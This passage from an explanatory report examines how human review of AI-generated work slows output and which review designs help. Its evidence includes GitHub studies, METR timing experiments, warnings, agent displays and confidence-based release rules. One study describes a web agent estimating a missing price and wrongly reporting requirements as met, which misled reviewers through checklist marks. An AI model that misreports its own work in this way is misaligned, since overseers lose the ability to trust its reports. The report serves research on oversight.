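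Most of the developers who had used AI for review said it made them faster, but they also reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than developers who hadn't used it. This may be because people with the longest queues have the most reason to try the tools, so it doesn't show that the tools slow reviewers down. About 9% of those invited to take the survey responded, and developers with strong views on the subject may have been more likely to do so.

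Automated tests can slow the work too. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that the success rate of software builds, in which a computer assembles and tests new code, has fallen to 70.8%, a five-year low. A failed build usually stops an error before it reaches users, so it indicates delay more than escaped errors.

### From written code to finished products

If review and other human steps slow work down, AI should increase early drafts much more than finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.

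Together, the three generations of tools they studied, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, had these effects:

| Measure of output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved batches of code changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a "weak link" model, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra output from the previous stage is useless without more human effort. The researchers estimate the elasticity at 0.25, which is low.

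A simplified version with one human stage shows what this implies. Let A be the amount of code and H the human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1 and equally important:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%, and unlimited growth in A would bring the total rise to only 26%. Beyond 2.8, a faster AI would therefore add almost nothing, while more human effort, or less need for it, could add a lot.

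Checking is only one of the stages that people handle. They also decide what to build, combine changes and launch products, and the data don't show how much each of these stages slows releases. Some teams release on a fixed schedule, so each release may contain more work. The number of releases also doesn't measure how useful they are. The researchers found more new apps in several of the four app marketplaces they examined, but no increase in the use of new apps during the first three months after release. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

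### Timing developers with and without AI

Timing people on the same kind of work with and without AI tests the break-even formula more directly. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran such an experiment in the first half of 2025. It let experienced open-source developers use AI on a random selection of their tasks, and they took 19% longer on those than on the rest. The result applies to tools that are now well out of date.

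METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools from August 2025. Ten developers from the original study took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

METR believes these figures understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

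Some developers did other work while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. The break-even formula counts only the minutes a person spends on a task. An agent might take three hours to produce a draft that needs 20 minutes of human attention, which saves labor but can lengthen the cycle time.

In a later survey by METR (2026) of technical workers (349 of them, according to O'Reilly), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR has some doubts about the size of these figures. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had in mind its earlier evidence that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. A gain in value also isn't necessarily a gain in speed, since someone may use AI to do better work in the same time.

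METR's experiments measured how long developers spent on their tasks but not how long colleagues spent reviewing the work. A developer could therefore save time in these experiments while the team as a whole lost time.

### Rework and the verification burden in other offices

Outside software, the evidence on speed comes mostly from surveys, often by companies with something to sell. BetterUp's estimate of about two hours per case of workslop is one example. *AI Is Quietly Adding to Your Manager's Workload*, the commercial website Founder Reports' account of its own survey, says that managers and senior leaders are more likely than other staff to have to redo work that relied too heavily on AI.

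This fits the escalation example above, in which saving each team member a little time fills up the manager's day. But managers review more work than other people do, so they would probably find more to redo even if AI drafts were no worse than human ones.

In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors That It's Erasing Any Productivity* (Wilkins, 2026), Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, describes checking AI work as a "verification burden", meaning the mental effort of regaining control over work that a person has partly handed to a system but still has to answer for. She argues that people usually know when something they are writing is finished, but not when they have checked enough. They don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like.

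In the break-even example, the colleague planned to check for 20 minutes. If he can't tell when to stop, he may check for 40, and using the AI then takes him two minutes longer than writing the memo by hand. He could use Lijo's formula to decide when to stop only if he knew the error rate. People who write a memo by hand also have to decide when to stop checking it, but they know which parts they were unsure of.

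This argument does not fully support Wilkins's claim that errors have eliminated AI's productivity gains at work. Demirer and colleagues found that most of the extra code did not lead to extra releases, but releases still rose by 30%. Checking can offset much of a gain without eliminating it, and a legal brief will need more checking than an email.

The burden can also drive away the best reviewers. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, warn that if expert reviewers resign, firms may replace them with junior staff who trust AI content more and approve it faster. In the queue model, faster reviews raise capacity and shorten the wait. Throughput and cycle time would both improve even as more errors got through, so a company that tracked only speed would not see the problem.

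### Delay from AI errors and from human errors

None of these studies separates delays caused by AI errors from delays caused by human errors. He et al. come closest, but they compare pull requests by author, not by whether they contained an error. The extra 20% for AI-authored changes may therefore have little to do with errors.

Checking can delay a change even when nothing is wrong with it. Reviewers may take longer over work they think AI wrote, as they did in Khojah and colleagues' eye-tracking study. They may also have to wait for explanations. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 49% of developers said that authors now fail to explain or justify a change more often, while 26% said this happens less often.

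To isolate the delay that errors cause, researchers could collect real AI and human drafts, have experts find the errors, and then follow each draft through an ordinary workflow. They would need to record the time spent on searching, waiting and repair separately, because AI and human errors may cause delays at different stages. For example, a reviewer might need two hours to find an AI's error in a memo, then get a corrected draft one minute later. She might find a colleague's error in half an hour, then wait until the next day for him to fix it. The AI's error would take four times as much of her time, but the colleague's would delay the memo longer.

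## Which changes to the review process help

A company can change what reviewers are accountable for, what it tells them about the AI, how the AI's work appears on their screens, and which work they see. A change can improve one outcome and worsen another, so a fair test measures the share of errors caught, the time spent, and how often reviewers reject or escalate correct work. On these measures, forced corrections, second reviewers and automated code review all have mixed results.

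### Making people answerable for accuracy

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants in a simulated flight task checked an automated aid more when they had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. These participants also made fewer errors of both omission and commission.

In *Automation Bias*, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also answer for their flights every day, so an experimenter's instruction may add little. Holding a finance manager accountable for a budget memo could likewise add little if they already sign it.

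Later studies with current AI suggest that the effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. Freelancers in Almog's study were less accurate when an evaluator could see how often they followed the AI. The evaluator saw the accuracy of both groups, so the experiment doesn't test whether monitoring accuracy helps. In Beck and colleagues' study, a small bonus for accuracy had no meaningful effect.

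Accountability could also increase needless escalation. If the manager gets blamed for a wrong memo but not for wasting an hour of the chief financial officer's time, she has a reason to send him everything. Wiles and colleagues' ticket rule avoided this by penalizing managers who asked for another review after a good one.

### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning takes almost no effort to add. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings, using an invented disease. Participants classified pictures of tissue samples as diseased or healthy, depending on whether they had more dark or light cells. With each of the first 60 samples, they saw a recommendation from a simulated AI. The AI was wrong about ten of these, all with the same nearly even mix of dark and light cells. Participants then classified 25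 more samples without the AI.

In the first experiment, 175 students read one of three descriptions of the AI:

| What students read about the AI | Their error rate on samples the AI got wrong |
|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |

The first two descriptions mean the same thing, and the difference between those groups could be chance. Only the first and last groups differed by a statistically significant amount, and only in the later half of the samples the AI got wrong. The warning did not make students noticeably worse on samples the AI got right, so they weren't simply rejecting more of its advice.

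Students who read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate best, guessing 22% on average when the actual rate was 17%, but they also followed its bad advice most often. People can evidently know roughly how often an AI fails without recognizing when it is failing.

The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, tested a general reminder that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. On the samples the AI got wrong, people who saw the reminder made errors about 17% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who didn't. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group that worked without the AI. The error rates were 32% with the reminder and 35% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People without the AI got only 4% of the same samples wrong.

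Across all 60 samples in the third experiment, people with the AI made errors about 6% of the time, and people without it about 3%. People could do this task well without the AI, so removing it would have helped far more than warning them about it.

Vicente and Matute also conclude that the reminder helped people avoid repeating the AI's mistakes after the AI was switched off, but the evidence for this is weak. In the third experiment, people who had seen the reminder then got 15% of the relevant samples wrong, compared with 24% for those who hadn't. That difference was not significant, although only the group without the reminder did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI.

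None of these warnings told people where to look. The AI failed only on nearly even mixes, so a warning about those might have worked better. The warning "check how the memo treats multi-year contracts" would probably help the finance manager more than "AI can make mistakes".

### Making the agent's work easier to inspect

Reviewers who know that an AI can fail still have to find its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people reviewing Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

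The first study used the agent's standard display, which shows a log of its actions, summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. One person saw that the agent wasn't on the official website but trusted it anyway.

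The second study tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist. But each display came with different tasks, so the checklist may have done best only because its tasks were easier.

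People who missed an error often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart may have encouraged this mistake because it showed a sensible plan but not whether the agent had carried out each step correctly.

In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log and compared this new display with the standard one. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and used each display for four.

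| Outcome | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants recognized a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants made only two more correct judgments out of 48 with the new display than with the standard one. The published averages imply that they recognized 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The gain came entirely from correct answers, of which they rejected two with the standard display and none with the new one. Even the gain in speed is uncertain with so few people.

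The rise in confidence could cause problems later in a workflow, because a reviewer who feels sure of a wrong answer is less likely to ask for a second opinion. The checklist's green check marks probably contributed to this rise. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own account of its work, so it showed a check mark even when the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement.

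A list of assumptions is probably more useful than a list of completed checks. If a budget memo came with the note "license contract counted in full this year", the manager could see what to question. She might move on if she saw a check mark beside "license cost verified".

### Releasing answers when the AI is confident

Another option is selective review, in which the system releases answers the AI is confident about and sends the rest to a person. This works well only if the AI's confidence is calibrated. For example, if it gives each of 100 answers an 80% chance of being right, about 80 of them should be right.

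*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested selective review on fact-checking. Agarwal and Moehring had also worked on the radiologist study, which found that most cases were best left to either a person or the AI alone. In the fact-checking study, the AI model GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated its estimates against known answers. About 1,500 people then judged statements while seeing the calibrated estimates.

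People did worse than the AI alone when it was confident, because they overruled it too often. When its probability estimate was 50%, its verdict was no better than chance, but people were right 62% of the time. The best rule was therefore to accept the AI's verdict when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and to have people judge the statements in between.

A second experiment, with about 2,000 people, tested this rule against the alternatives:

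| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

If the AI had decided every statement, it would have been right 73.3% of the time. Selective review beat both the AI alone and people assisted by it, and took less than half the human time of having people judge every statement. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain statements barely helped.

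Agarwal and colleagues found that people overruled the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, not because they underestimated the AI. A warning that AI makes mistakes could therefore have made their decisions worse.

The researchers also calculated how the rule would work with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger 2026 model, with web access. The model alone was right 86.4% of the time. Sending the least certain 13.9% of statements to people would raise accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points. Per 1,000 statements, that is 139 human reviews for about four more correct verdicts. At 45 seconds per review, each extra correct verdict takes about 26 minutes of human time, so the reviews are worth doing only if a wrong verdict wastes more time than that.

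Even this small gain is uncertain because it is a prediction based on how people responded to the older model's estimates. The researchers also examined 20 of the new model's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous entries in the answer key.

### Putting a cap on the error rate

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, developed a method for a company to release as much AI work as possible while keeping errors below a fixed limit. One AI writes an answer, and a second AI scores it from 0 to 1 and gives feedback. The first AI can then revise the answer, for up to ten rounds. A release rule sets the minimum score and the maximum number of rounds, and any answer that doesn't reach the score within that limit goes to a person.

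Before the company uses a rule, experts mark a sample of the answers that rule would release. The rule passes only if so few are wrong that its true error rate is very probably below the cap. The test is stricter when there are more rules to choose from, because at least one bad rule is more likely to pass by luck. The company adopts whichever passing rule releases the most answers, or has people handle everything if none passes.

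Cho and Sun tried the method on questions about financial reports. They set a cap of 5% and allowed at most a 10% chance of adopting a rule that breaks it. With 1,000 marked answers, the AI handled an average of 2.5% of the questions, because in most trials no rule passed. With 5,000, it handled 24.17%. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. The marks came from an existing answer key that the researchers corrected with AI help, so the study doesn't show how well the method works with busy experts in an office.

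Relying on the second AI's scores without expert marking worked badly. Four of the six rules that did this released 77–87% of the answers, but 5.7–8.2% of the released answers were wrong. The other two required several perfect scores in a row and released at most 1.3% of the answers. Even answers that scored at least 0.95 five times in a row were wrong 5.7% of the time, so a score of 0.95 did not mean a 95% chance of being right.

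Gathering the evidence takes a lot of expert time. On a set of harder questions, 800 marked answers were not enough to approve any rule under the 5% cap, although the best rule had an error rate of about 1.5%. A rule needs more marked answers the closer its true error rate is to the cap, and halving the gap requires about four times as many.

If marking an answer takes as long as an ordinary review, an office recovers the time spent on 5,000 marks only after about 21,000 more questions (5,000/0.2417). An office that already reviews every AI answer could get much of this evidence from its normal work if it keeps careful records.

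### An example with 1,000 budget lines

Suppose a finance department has 1,000 AI-drafted budget lines and wants no more than 2% of the lines it releases without review to be wrong. It has sorted them by the AI's confidence, and past checks suggest how many errors each group contains:

| AI's confidence | Lines | Expected errors | Error rate if the department releases this group and all groups above it |
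|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |
| High | 200 | 8 | 1.4% |
| Medium | 200 | 20 | 3.3% |
| Low | 100 | 40 | 7.0% |

The department can release the top two groups, or 700 lines, and stay under the cap. People review the other 300, which contain 60 of the 70 errors. At five minutes per line, this takes 25 hours instead of about 83.

The cap doesn't cover the lines that people review. If they catch 70% of the errors, they miss 18 of the 60. With the ten released errors, that leaves 28 wrong lines out of 1,000, or 2.8%. Reviewing everything at the same catch rate would leave 21. Selective review saves 58 hours but lets seven more errors through. The difference in errors might be smaller in practice, because reviewers may stay more alert when one line in five is wrong instead of one in 14.

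Under the rule, the department also releases some lines that are worth checking. Reviewing the 200 lines in the high-confidence group would take 1,000 minutes and catch 5.6 errors on average. If catching each error saves 590 minutes, as in Lijo's example, the total saving is about 3,300 minutes. The cap allows the department to release these lines only because the 500 safer ones bring down the average. The department would save the most time by releasing only the very-high-confidence group.

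If the AI's confidence is wrong and the top group contains 15 errors instead of two, the 700 released lines contain 23 errors, or 3.3%, well over the cap. The reviewers would not notice, because they never see those lines. The department can find the problem by checking a random sample of the lines it releases.

That sample has to be fairly large. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, the department would need to check 149 released lines and find no errors. A system with a true error rate of 1.4% would pass this test only about 12% of the time, even though it meets the cap. With a larger sample that allowed for a few errors, such a system would pass more often, but checking would take longer.

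The cap can also fail when the work changes. Suppose that among the lines it releases, the AI gets 1% of ordinary lines and 20% of multi-year contracts wrong. If 14 of the 700 lines are multi-year contracts, the department should expect about ten errors. If 70 of them are, it should expect about 20 errors, or 2.9%, although the AI hasn't changed. Cho and Sun's guarantee also applies only while the AI and the mix of tasks stay the same, so a new version of the model would need new evidence.

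### Owners, volume limits and planned reviewer time

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, treats the organization as one of three influences on automation bias, alongside the user and the technical design. The organizational measures below are proposals, supported by arithmetic and by experiments on related questions. A company could test one by introducing it in half of its teams and planting the same errors in every team's work. It could then compare how many errors the teams caught, how long their reviews took and how often they escalated correct work.

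One proposal is to give each AI agent a named human owner. The finance manager would then know whom to tell about the license error, and the owner could fix the rule that misreads multi-year contracts. But the owner of an agent that writes 300 memos a month can't vouch for every figure, so each memo still needs a reviewer who is responsible for it.

tianpan.co's *The Accountability Transfer Problem* (2026), a blog post, recommends requiring explicit human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and logging who gave it and when. Such a log would help a company trace a decision, but it can't show whether the person opened the ledger first. Formal responsibility may not be enough to ensure a careful check, as the pilot study and Sullivan & Cromwell's filing suggest.

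The economists Fahn and Li, who helped develop the bad-jobs model, propose promoting people for catching subtle errors instead of rewarding speed and volume. This might make careful review more attractive, but it could encourage people to flag too much, and it would favor reviewers who happen to receive worse drafts. Planting errors, as Yin and colleagues suggest, would help with the second problem because the company could give every reviewer the same number to find.

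They also propose doing more of the checking before the AI starts, by defining what counts as correct and writing tests for it. For the budget memo, the department could specify that the cost of a multi-year contract must be spread over its term, then test every memo for this automatically. That could prevent the license error in all twelve memos, though it wouldn't catch mistakes nobody had thought to test for.

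A limit on incoming volume could keep reviewers from being overwhelmed. Over the long run,

average time in review = average number of memos in review / memos finished per day

If the manager finishes eight memos a day and accepts no more than four at a time, a memo spends at most half a day with her on average. But any others wait with their drafters, so the board may not get its memos any sooner. The limit speeds up the whole workflow only if drafters respond by sending fewer memos or checking them better. It might still improve quality if a shorter queue makes the manager less tempted to skim.

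Companies can also plan reviewer time before they increase AI output. In the example with 1,000 budget lines, people need 25 hours to review 300 lines. The department should set aside about 31 hours, so that reviewers are busy no more than 80% of the time and the queue stays short.

The department also needs reviewer time in reserve. If a random check shows that the released lines exceed the 2% cap, it should stop releasing them and have people review all 1,000, which takes about 83 hours. If it has only 31 hours available, it will have to delay the budget or keep releasing lines that it knows are too often wrong.
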